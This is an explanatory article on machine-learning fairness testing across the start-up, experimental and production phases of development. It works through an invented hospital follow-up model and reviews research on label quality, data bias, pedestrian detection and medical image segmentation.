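# The three phases of machine-learning development and where fairness checks fit

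## The three phases and the measures of fairness

In machine learning, a computer derives the rule for a task from recorded cases, so no programmer has to write it. Lenders use the resulting programs to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are at risk. Because these programs affect people, developers also test whether they treat groups such as men and women differently. Most of this fairness testing happens late, on a finished model. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) proposes an additional, earlier test. To show where it belongs, the paper divides the development of a machine-learning system into a start-up phase, an experimental phase and a production phase.

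### How a supervised model is made

The Delft study concerns supervised learning, in which a computer learns from cases with recorded answers. For example, a hospital that can offer a follow-up visit to some of the patients it discharges might want a model to select them. Each past patient is one example. The features are the facts in the patient's file that the model may use, such as age, diagnosis, length of stay and number of earlier admissions. The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, which is 1 if the patient needed a follow-up visit and 0 if not. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs on the past examples match their labels as closely as the algorithm can make them. The model can then use the features of a newly discharged patient, who has no label yet, to predict 1 or 0. Many models first compute a score between 0 and 1 and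 then use a cut-off to convert it to 1 or 0.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so a good result on those examples is weak evidence of how it will do on new patients. Developers therefore set aside some labelled examples before training, called the held-out test set, and use them only for evaluation. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) typically compute a measure such as accuracy on held-out examples and compare the result with that of the model already in service. Shome and colleagues shuffled their data and kept 25% for testing.

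Keeping the test set strictly separate matters for fairness as well as accuracy, because a fairness correction tuned on the test records would look better on those records than on others. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn universities about struggling students, held back 42,138 student records for testing and did not use them to fit the models, calibrate their probabilities or choose the settings of fairness corrections.

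The hospital is invented, but this use of predictive AI is common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues surveyed nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US for *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). They found that 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, and that identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up care was one of its two most common uses. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% evaluated at least some of their models for bias and 57% evaluated all or most of them. About half of the hospitals replied to the survey, and the published figures do not separate checks on data from checks on predictions.

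### What happens in each phase

In the start-up phase, the team turns raw records into a labelled dataset. It collects the records, removes the wrong or unusable ones and labels the rest. For the hospital, this means collecting discharge files from its wards, deleting duplicates and having staff establish who needed a visit. Shome and colleagues stress this work for safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone. *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2022) had already given one reason: high-risk fields almost never have an existing dataset, so practitioners must collect their own.

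In the experimental phase, the team uses the labelled dataset to produce a trained model with test results. They choose features, train several models, compare them and try again. Correctness is the obvious standard of comparison. Shome and colleagues add what software engineers call non-functional properties, which are qualities other than giving the right answer, including fairness and security. Their diagram has no separate box for the split into training and test records. *AI Workflow*, a chapter of a Harvard textbook, places the split in a preparation stage between labelling and training.

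The production phase begins when the hospital starts using the model. The model takes in new patients' records and produces decisions about real visits, while the team accumulates data it can use to train the next model. Unlike a conventional program, which often halts with an error message when it has a serious fault, a model keeps returning predictions after they have gone wrong. The Delft authors therefore consider continuous monitoring necessary, with an update whenever performance falls below a certain threshold.

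Faults can be just as hard to notice during development. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks*, studied the checks that practitioners write into notebooks, the interactive documents in which they build most prototypes. In one of their cases, a score is computed on misaligned predictions and labels. The code may run and the number may look plausible, but it is wrong. A gap between groups of patients also goes unnoticed until someone computes it.

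The Delft diagram marks two points at which a team can measure fairness. Before training, the team can compute a data fairness metric, which needs only the labels and each person's group. After training, it can compute a model fairness metric on the predictions. The diagram marks the later test as current practice and the earlier one as the authors' proposal, with a green arrow for the shift. "Shift" is slightly misleading, since in the text the authors test at both points. In their experiment, they took the labels for the data metric from the training records, after the split, but the metric does not depend on the split, so the hospital could compute it as soon as its labels are complete.

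Shome and colleagues took a new step by asking whether a team can use a fairness measure on the labels, before training, to learn anything about the measure on the predictions. They found that it can under some conditions. They wrote that all existing solutions evaluated fairness after training, but techniques for correcting the data before training were already about ten years old. The measures they applied to the labels came from an existing software library, AI Fairness 360.

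Fairness is still often considered late in development. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), a review of material published outside academic journals, concludes that fairness gets most attention during or after model development and little in early design. It attributes 55 recorded units to model training and the reduction of bias, and 9 to fairness testing and evaluation. These are counts of what people write about, and practice may differ. Other work considers fairness earlier. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) presents FairPrep, a benchmark that measures fairness in the data before training and in the model afterwards. *Fairness*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, calls for discussion of fairness in every phase of development and during operation.

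### Where the division comes from

The three phases group nine stages that the Delft researchers adopted from Microsoft. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Amershi, Begel and colleagues described how teams at the company build products with machine-learning components. They interviewed 14 software engineers, most of them senior, and then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 people on internal mailing lists about AI and machine learning. They received 551 replies, about 13%. Data and applied scientists made up 42% of the respondents and software engineers 32%.

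Microsoft teams already used the nine-stage workflow before the interviews and the survey, and it resembles older schemes from data mining. The questionnaire took the stages as given and asked how much time people spent on each. The study is therefore good evidence about how engineers at one large company worked within this scheme, but much weaker evidence that development everywhere falls into nine stages. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) notes that no lifecycle model is universally accepted.

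The table below gives the stages in order, with the phase to which each belongs in the Delft division.

| Stage | Phase | What the team does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requirements | Start-up, by position | Decides what machine learning can usefully do and which type of model suits the problem | Settles on a yes-or-no model for follow-up visits |
| Data collection | Start-up | Finds existing datasets or gathers its own | Draws discharge files from the wards |
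| Data cleaning | Start-up | Removes inaccurate or noisy records | Deletes duplicates and test entries |
| Data labelling | Start-up | Assigns the right answer to each record | Marks who needed a visit |
| Feature engineering | Experimental | Extracts and selects informative features | Counts each patient's earlier admissions |
| Model training | Experimental | Trains and tunes the chosen models on the labelled data | Fits several candidate models |
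| Model evaluation | Experimental | Tests the model on separate data with measures chosen in advance | Compares errors, overall and by group |
| Model deployment | Production | Installs the model where it will run | Connects it to the discharge system |
| Model monitoring | Production | Watches for errors in real use | Reviews the selections every month |

The model requirements stage is hard to place in the three phases. It is the first box in the Delft diagram, ahead of data collection, which puts it in the start-up phase, but the written description of that phase covers only collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Those are the three stages that Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft classed as data-oriented. They classed model requirements as model-oriented, along with feature engineering and every later stage. The stage matters for fairness because it is where the hospital decides that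 the model should predict the need for a visit rather than, say, the cost of a readmission, and every later fairness measure assumes that choice.

Shome and colleagues also changed the arrows. In the Microsoft diagram, model evaluation and model monitoring can lead back to any earlier stage, and a smaller arrow runs from training back to feature engineering. In the Delft version, every stage of the experimental and production phases can lead back to any earlier one, and another arrow carries training data from production into the next iteration. Shome and colleagues credit a second source for the diagram, *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), which argues that errors in the input data can cancel any gain in speed or accuracy and that teams should treat their data as a production asset.

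The division into three phases is best treated as a convenience. It takes up one paragraph and one diagram in a workshop paper that mainly reports an experiment. Two years earlier, the same authors had described the sequence in prose as data work, then "a highly experimental phase", then production. In their 2026 notebook study, Shome and colleagues returned to six of the Microsoft-style stages, from data collection to evaluation, and did not use the phases.

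### Measuring fairness on the hospital's records

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patient records and divides them by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which nobody may base unfair treatment. Group A has 800 records and group B has 200. A follow-up visit is a benefit, so a label or prediction of 1 is the positive, favourable outcome. Group B receives that outcome less often and is the disadvantaged group. In practice the team would take the labels from the training records and the predictions from the test set, but this example uses the same 1,000 records for both to keep the arithmetic in whole patients.

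| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 800 | 200 |
| Label 1 (needed a visit) | 240 | 40 |
| Label 1, and the model selects the patient | 192 | 32 |
| Label 1, and the model misses the patient | 48 | 8 |
| Label 0, and the model selects the patient | 56 | 16 |
| Label 0, and the model passes over the patient | 504 | 144 |
| Patients selected in all | 248 | 48 |

Four rates follow from these counts. The base rate, the share of a group with a positive label, is 240/800 = 0.30 in group A and 40/200 = 0.20 in group B. The selection rate, the share of a group to whom the model gives a positive prediction, is 248/800 = 0.31 in group A and 48/200 = 0.24 in group B. The true positive rate, the share of patients with label 1 whom the model selects, is 0.8 in both groups (192/240 in A and 32/40 in B). The false positive rate, the share of patients with label 0 whom the model selects, is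 0.1 in both groups (56/560 in A and 16/160 in B).

The Delft study uses two fairness measures, and each exists in a version for labels and a version for predictions. Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and D for the group, with D = 1 for the advantaged group and D = 0 for the disadvantaged one. The statistical parity difference is the positive rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the advantaged group:

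- on the labels, P(Y = 1 | D = 0) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1) = 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10
- on the predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | D = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | D = 1) = 0.24 − 0.31 = −0.07

The disparate impact ratio divides the two rates that the statistical parity difference subtracts. It is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 on the labels and 0.24/0.31 = 0.77 on the predictions. Perfect parity would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Neither measure shows whether any individual prediction was right.

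Equalised odds, by contrast, concerns errors, and requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. FairPrep reports the average of the gaps in the two rates, which is compact but doesn't show which rate differs. It also reports the gap in true positive rates alone, as equal opportunity. For the hospital's model both gaps are zero, so it satisfies equalised odds even though it fails statistical parity. Its accuracy is 87% for group A and 88% for group B, which doesn't reveal either result.

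This disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. A group's selection rate is made up of the patients whom the model selects rightly and those whom it selects wrongly. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

selection rate = t × b + f × (1 − b) = f + (t − f) × b.

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 in both groups, the selection rate is 0.1 + 0.7b, so the gap in selection rates is 0.7 times the gap in base rates, or 0.7 × (−0.10) = −0.07. Under equalised odds, the gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the model selects patients who need a visit and patients who do not at the same rate, so it is useless for identifying who needs one.

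The hospital could force parity by selecting 62 patients from group B instead of 48. If the 14 extra visits go to the 8 patients the model missed and 6 patients with label 0, group B's true positive rate rises to 1.0 and its false positive rate to about 0.14, while group A's rates stay at 0.8 and 0.1. If all 14 go to patients with label 0, group B's false positive rate rises to 0.19. Any choice of the 14 changes at least one of group B's rates, so the hospital has to decide which kind of equality it wants.

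A report of a fairness measure also has to state which outcome counts as positive. *Fairness Theatre* treats predicted success as the positive prediction, although the students who get support are those without it, and warns readers used to the opposite convention to swap the two. Switching the positive outcome only flips the sign of a difference, but it changes the size of a ratio. If the hospital counted "no visit" as positive, the ratio on the predictions for the same model and patients would be 0.76/0.69 = 1.10, which looks much closer to 1 than 0.77 does.

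Only the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio can be used before training. Error-based measures such as the true positive rate compare predictions with labels, and before training there are no predictions. Comparing the labels with themselves gives a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, regardless of the data. Shome and colleagues attribute the absence of error-based measures from their study to a lack of library code, but the lack of predictions seems to be a more basic obstacle.

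The gap in a particular set of labels also differs from the gap in the process that generates them. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) reserves the term data fairness for that process, and points out that the process is what to study if a team expects to update its model often. With only 200 records from group B, the hospital's label gap of −0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to −0.04. Next year's records could easily show a gap half that size even if nothing at the hospital changed.

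The hospital can calculate sampling error, but errors in the labels are harder to calculate, and equalised odds is calculated as if every label were true. Suppose that 20 of the 160 patients in group B with label 0 needed a visit but nobody recorded it. The real rate of need in group B would be 60 in 200, the same 30% as in group A. If the model selected those 20 patients at the same rate as the others with label 0, it would select 2 of them. Its true positive rate in group B would still be 0.8 according to the records, but the real rate would be 34 out of 60, or 0.57.

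## The start-up phase: collecting, cleaning and labelling data for safety-critical uses

In the start-up phase, the team decides whose files to use, which records to discard and who judges whether a patient needed a visit. This is when the 20 patients in group B whose need nobody recorded would have entered the hospital's dataset. Later tests rarely expose mistakes in these decisions, so safety engineers examine the data as well as the model.

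### Why safety-critical work begins with the data

Engineers who build conventional braking software write a specification and check the code against it. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so thousands of labelled pictures serve as part of a pedestrian detector's specification. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that a learned component is safe enough to use, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write that the data "encode the requirements" for the model. If no picture contains a person in a wheelchair, the developers have not specified that the detector must recognise wheelchair users.

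Leaving requirements implicit in the data works tolerably for common situations but badly for rare ones. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a step-by-step method for building a safety argument, therefore requires developers to write explicit safety requirements too, for example that a detector must identify people whatever their pose. Dangerous scenes are also hard to collect. No team can practicably gather many recordings of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, for example. Teams fill such gaps with simulated scenes or altered copies of real images. They must then show that these resemble what the system will encounter, which Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem.

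A hospital can't responsibly release an eye-screening model and improve it by waiting to see which patients go blind, as a shop might improve a product recommender by seeing which suggestions customers ignore. Testing before release also has limits. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant, which engineers can test only partially because it has to work with so many kinds of weather and road marking. Under AMLAS, a team gathers separate verification data to look for realistic ways the model may fail, and hides this data from the developers so that they can't fit the model to those cases.

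### Collecting the data

AMLAS prescribes two records, whether a team gathers its own data or reuses an existing dataset. The data requirements state beforehand what the data must contain, and the data generation log records the decisions the team made along the way. If the team films roads from an experimental car instead of the one that will go on sale, it has to explain in the log why the pictures are still valid.

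The source of the data largely determines which people it covers. Burn registries often over-represent patients at well-equipped specialist centres in rich countries, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, while burns are common in poor, rural and war-affected places. In studies that rely on volunteers, almost all the participants can be between 20 and 40 years old.

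Instruments also add errors. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* explains that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, differ in accuracy between racial groups. Two patients with the same oxygen level may therefore enter the dataset with different readings. The column that records each patient's race or ethnicity may also be wrong, and every later comparison between groups depends on it. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* describes hospitals that collect this information inconsistently and staff who may misclassify patients.

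Researchers disagree about how much harm under-representation does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed more and more of the disadvantaged group from the training data and found that the gap in true positive rates stayed roughly constant in all the datasets. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) found that leaving Black faces out of the training data for face detectors widened disparities more than leaving out any other ethnic group. These results do not flatly contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ. A plausible explanation is that under-representation does little harm when the same features predict the outcome for everyone, but more when the group's input data differ from those of other groups.

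Small groups also make test results less precise, whatever their effect on training. Only 40 of the hospital's patients in group B needed a visit, so the true positive rate of 0.8 in that group has a margin of error of about 0.12. For the 240 patients in group A who needed a visit, the margin is about 0.05.

### Cleaning the data

Cleaning involves removing duplicates and unusable records, converting measurements to a common format and handling missing values. In medicine, missing values are the hardest of these to handle, and AMLAS cites rates of 30% to 80%. The team has to record in the log how it handled missing values and why. The log is far more useful for fairness checks if it also includes the number of records deleted for each group.

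Suppose the hospital deletes every file without a recent blood test. This removes 5% of group A (40 files) and 25% of group B (50 files), because patients in group B have less access to a laboratory. Group B's share of the data falls from 20% to 16.5%. If 20 of the 50 deleted patients had needed a visit, the base rate in group B falls from 40/200 = 0.20 to 20/150 = 0.13. If the base rate in group A stays at 0.30, the deletions alone widen the gap between the groups' base rates in the labels from 0.10 to 0.17.

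Filling in the missing values keeps these people in the data, but the filled-in values are only estimates. AMLAS gives the example of estimating missing blood pressure from age with a line fitted to the training records. If blood pressure rises with age differently in the two groups and most of the records come from group A, the estimates for group B will resemble group A's values.

A missing value may also carry information. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied 1,254 scans of the neck, 13 of which had no recorded age. All 13 came from patients over 89, probably because US rules on anonymising health records restrict the release of exact ages above that limit. Routine deletion of incomplete records would have removed some of the oldest patients. The researchers instead put them in the group aged 60 and over.

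### Labelling the data

For a loan or a hospital readmission, the label may already exist in the records. For images, people usually have to make it. Bangert, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning Performance in Labeling Radiology Images Is 90% Effective*, distinguish four common tasks:

- classification, which assigns the whole image to a category such as "tumour"
- detection, which puts a rectangle around each object
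- instance segmentation, which traces the outline of each object separately
- semantic segmentation, which divides the whole image into regions by category and does not separate objects of the same kind.

Tracing outlines takes 2 to 15 minutes per image in simple cases, and three people typically label each image. If each of them spends 10 minutes per image, labelling 100,000 images takes the equivalent of more than 24 years of one person's working time. In radiology, the labellers have to be radiologists, who can't see patients while they are labelling.

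Crowdsourcing sites, where anyone can sign up to do small tasks for pay, offer cheaper labour. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested how much label quality depends on the labellers and their instructions. They had 708 crowd workers and 156 employees of four labelling companies outline instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Each person received a short text, a longer text, or the longer text with example pictures. The longer text alone did not significantly improve the labels. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, in which the outline did not overlap the instrument at all, by a median of 34% across the five suppliers of labour. With other factors equal, a company employee's odds of a severe error were less than a tenth of a crowd worker's.

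The task suited laypeople, who can learn to recognise a surgical instrument from a picture. Judging the depth of a burn takes clinical training, and even trained staff may be less accurate for some skin tones, according to the review of burn care. Example pictures that show only light skin would do little to help. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions registered with the main society for medical image computing published no labelling instructions.

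Labelling instructions must also cover cases that seem trivial but that two people might label differently. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. For a detector that must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, AMLAS suggests telling labellers to mark the part of the body closest to the road.

#### Measuring agreement

When several people label the same items, the simplest measure of their consistency is the share of items on which they agree. This flatters them when one answer is common. Two nurses who answered "no visit" for most files would often agree even if neither had read them. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two labellers, corrects for this:

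κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong.

Suppose two nurses at the hospital independently read 100 files from each group.

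| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "visit" | 20 | 10 |
| Only the first nurse says "visit" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second nurse says "visit" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "no visit" | 60 | 70 |

The two nurses agree on 80 files in each group, so p_o = 0.80. In group A each nurse says "visit" for 30% of the files. By chance, both would say "visit" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the files and "no visit" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which gives p_e = 0.58 and κ = 0.22/0.42 = 0.52. In group B each nurse says "visit" for 20%, so p_e = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 and κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.38.

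Kappa is lower in group B, although the nurses disagree equally often in both groups, because they rarely say "visit" in group B. Comparing kappa between groups with different base rates can therefore mislead. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI on the files of blood-cancer patients, experts agreed on 75% of one set of simple questions, but kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "False". Because of this effect, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. On one question, raw agreement was 74%, AC1 was 0.60 and kappa was 0.31. A team that compares groups should at least publish the raw agreement for each.

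High agreement between labellers does not prove that the labels are right. If two nurses label a patient as having needed help only when someone phoned the ward, they will agree perfectly, but both will miss patients who needed help and had nobody to call for them.

#### Settling disagreements

A team can settle disagreements by majority vote or by discussion, which medical researchers call adjudication. A vote takes less work, but it overrules a specialist who is the only one to spot something. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compared the two methods for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A majority vote of three retina specialists identified 88.1% of the cases that discussion classed as moderate or worse. AMLAS cites the same research as finding that a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms after a switch from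 majority labels to adjudicated ones.

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes a procedure for labelling retinal images. Two specialists first graded each image independently. If they still disagreed after each had graded it three times, a senior specialist alone decided the grade.

In the main set of blood-cancer files, experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 questions, and adjudication settled another 143. The researchers excluded the last 31 because the experts abstained. Excluding questions is honest when nobody knows the answer, but it makes the remaining data easier than real cases. If one group's files are more often ambiguous, it also removes more of that group's difficult cases from the test.

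#### Labels made by machines

Experts can check an existing outline on an image in 10 to 20 seconds, but drawing one takes several minutes. Bangert and colleagues therefore propose having experts label the most informative images first, training a model on those images to label the rest, and having experts review the model's labels. In three trials on image classification, this method reduced human labelling by 56% to 93%.

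Many teams publish machine-made labels without review, and the quality of these labels can differ between groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less well in some languages than in others. How much a model learns such errors depends partly on whether it can recognise the group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, introduced errors into 30% of one subgroup's labels, all in the same direction. The results varied with the subgroup's size and how easily a model could distinguish it from the others.

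### What safety assurance requires of data

Ashmore and colleagues list four properties that data for a safety-critical system should have, and AMLAS turns them into requirements that a team must write down and check.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data match the setting in which the system will work | A set of German road signs does not suit a car for British roads |
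| Complete | The data cover the range of conditions that the system will meet | A car that drives at all hours needs scenes in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lamps |
| Balanced | No class or important feature is too scarce | Men supplied 93.6% of the data for a model that predicts acute kidney failure in both sexes |
| Accurate | Measurements and labels are correct | All labellers mark a pedestrian's position at the same part of the body |

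Collecting a complete dataset quickly becomes impossible as the number of conditions grows. AMLAS gives the example of a system that must recognise 43 road signs at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and at 8 degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Covering several groups of people as well would multiply that number again. AMLAS accepts that most practical datasets will have gaps, provided that the team finds them and justifies leaving them.

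Balancing a dataset can make it less relevant. Children are a small share of the pedestrians a car meets, so a dataset with equal numbers of children and adults would misrepresent those pedestrians, while a representative sample would contain few children to learn from. A dataset can also be balanced by diagnosis but not by sex, with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients who are almost all men. Ashmore and colleagues consider such imbalances easy to detect, but class their effect on the model and their correction as unsolved problems. This fits the conflicting experiments on under-representation.

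Neither document sets numerical thresholds for all systems, so much depends on the team's own justification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows what this involves for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The records include the data requirements, a report justifying them, separate development and verification data, and the data generation log. The labelled dataset alone is 185 GB.

### What practitioners report

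Few of the AI practitioners interviewed for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) worked under anything like these controls. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 practitioners for about 75 minutes each: 23 in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa. The practitioners worked in high-stakes fields such as cancer diagnosis, road safety, lending and wildlife protection. About three quarters had collected their data from scratch.

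The researchers looked for what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data sets off further problems later in the project. Of the 53 people, 92% had experienced at least one and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. The paper traces them to four causes, which could overlap:

- **An unstable physical world (54.7%).** Teams trained models on clean data and released them into messy surroundings. Models for eye disease failed when specks of dust appeared on the images, and a slight movement of a traffic camera could stop a system from detecting violations. These problems took up to two or three years to appear.
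- **Too little knowledge of the field (43.4%).** One team predicted where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predictions, and the team learned that its data lacked most of the past attacks.
- **Conflicting rewards (32.1%).** Nurses, farmers and patrollers often had to collect data on top of their normal work for little or no extra pay. In one project they forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes.
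- **Poor documentation (20.8%).** One robotics team lost four months of medical data because of missing descriptions and unexplained changes of format. Elsewhere, a field note as minor as the time of a lunch break rescued a large dataset.

These percentages describe the people interviewed and cannot serve as failure rates for projects in general. The researchers found participants through professional networks, personal contacts and referrals, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone at work. They sorted the answers into categories through discussion and did not calculate how consistently two readers would have sorted them. The study had no comparison group from low-stakes fields, so it can't show that cascades are more common where lives are at risk. It gives much stronger evidence of how small faults in data grow, because practitioners from different countries and fields described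 similar sequences of events.

### Pedestrian detection: missing labels for age

The interviews do not measure harm to particular groups. To measure it, researchers need to know who is in the data, and most road datasets do not record this. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to add the information themselves before they could test pedestrian detectors for fairness. Two people independently labelled pedestrians in four datasets as child or adult and as male or female, and an arbitrator helped resolve conflicts. The labellers' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, only 591, or 3%, were children.

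The researchers then ran eight widely studied detectors on the images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Across all images, the gaps by gender and skin tone were small, at 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points. By day, the detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

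Brandão (2019) had already reported the gap for children in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, where all 24 detectors tested missed children more often. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the training data, because Li and colleagues used detectors that were already trained and did not vary that data. They suspect that size plays a part, since children take up fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small objects. If so, adding more pictures of children standing close to the camera would help little.

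*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares groups of pedestrians of similar height in the image and examines which hidden joints make a person harder to detect. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that a small set of labelled street photographs cannot separate these causes of poor detection.

The choice of which pedestrians to label also limits the result. Li and colleagues labelled only figures that were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, because people cannot reliably judge the age or gender of the rest. Children are shorter, so they fall below the 50-pixel limit at closer distances than adults do. The measured gap therefore covers only the easier cases and leaves out, for example, a child half hidden behind a parked car.

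### Medical imaging: labels that are worse for one group

Breast MRI allows a more direct test of labelling, because the public MAMA-MIA dataset contains two outlines of the tumour for each of 1,506 patients, one by expert radiologists and one by a segmentation model. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared them by Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two outlines divided by their combined size. The score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. The average score was 0.81 for women under 40 and 0.86 for women over 55.

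The dataset combines four collections, and pooling them hid other differences. The gap between ethnic groups in the share of high-scoring outlines was 3 percentage points overall but 10 within one collection. A team can discover this only if it has recorded which collection each scan came from.

In a second study, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), the same researchers trained new models on data from 349 women in each of three age groups. They varied the labels used for training and testing, and measured the gap in average Dice score between the best- and worst-scoring age groups.

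| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.040 |
| Expert | Machine | 0.056 |
| Machine | Expert | 0.066 |
| Expert, with equal shares of easy and hard cases in each age group | Expert | 0.036 |
| Expert, but machine outlines for the younger women's clearest cases | Expert | 0.042 |
| Expert, but machine outlines for the older women's clearest cases | Expert | 0.057 |

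Evaluating the model against machine-made labels made the gap between age groups look 40% larger than it was. Training on those labels widened the real gap by 66%. Using equal numbers of women from each age group, and even equal shares of hard cases, did not remove it. The researchers conclude that tumours in younger women are harder to learn for reasons that case counts don't capture. Those tumours were on average 66% larger and varied more in size.

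The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Each gap has a standard error of roughly 0.016, and the paper does not test whether the gaps differ significantly from one another. It also describes the swaps of clear cases as having no meaningful effect, although the gap rose to 0.057 when the swapped labels belonged to older women. A second measure, the difference between young and older women in the share of good outlines, hardly changed in that test. It rose from 0.080 to 0.115 when the model was trained entirely on machine-made labels, so the evidence for an effect from those labels is stronger. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a competition on the same data, compares results by age, menopausal status and breast density.

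Machine-made labels can distort a fairness test in another way. Juni and colleagues scored one model's outlines for 76 neck scans twice, against expert labels and against a second model's output. Both models had learned from some of the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. With the machine labels, the average Dice score rose from 0.897 to 0.973, and the gap between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a scale of 100. Yet 11 of 63 statistical tests showed a significant difference between groups with the machine labels, all of them for age, compared with none with the expert labels.

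The smaller gap became statistically significant because scores within each age group now varied only a quarter as much, so the test could detect a difference too small to matter to a patient. Juni and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a fairness result state who or what made the reference labels, and give the size of the gap as well as its significance.

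## Checking the data for unfairness before training

Once its labels are complete, the hospital can look for unfairness before it trains the model that will select patients. It can count the patients in each group, compare the groups' labels, check whether the labels are equally reliable across groups, and look for features that reveal a patient's group. The first two checks take only arithmetic, but the last two usually involve training a small auxiliary model, which the team discards afterwards.

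### What a team can check

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures representation as the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share, which for the hospital is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. This difference means little until it is compared with the groups' shares of the patients the hospital discharges. It is unremarkable if group B makes up a fifth of those patients, but worrying if it makes up a third.

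The label gap is the statistical parity difference on the labels, here −0.10. One figure for the whole dataset can hide a wider gap in part of it, for example among patients from one ward. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes E-FAIR-DB, a tool by Azzalini and colleagues for finding such gaps. It searches a table for dependencies between protected attributes and outcomes, such as race and loan approval, and ranks those that may be discriminatory.

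Neither the counts nor the gap shows whether the labels are right. The most direct test is to get more accurate labels for a sample of patients. If the hospital phoned 50 of the 160 group B patients with label 0, it could expect to find about six of the 20 whose need nobody recorded. Also phoning a sample from group A would show whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

A cheaper signal comes from an auxiliary model trained on the labels. The team measures how well the model's scores separate positive from negative cases, usually by the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The Separation Difference, proposed in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, is the average of two differences:

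- the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group
- the AUC for advantaged positives against disadvantaged negatives minus the AUC for disadvantaged positives against advantaged negatives.

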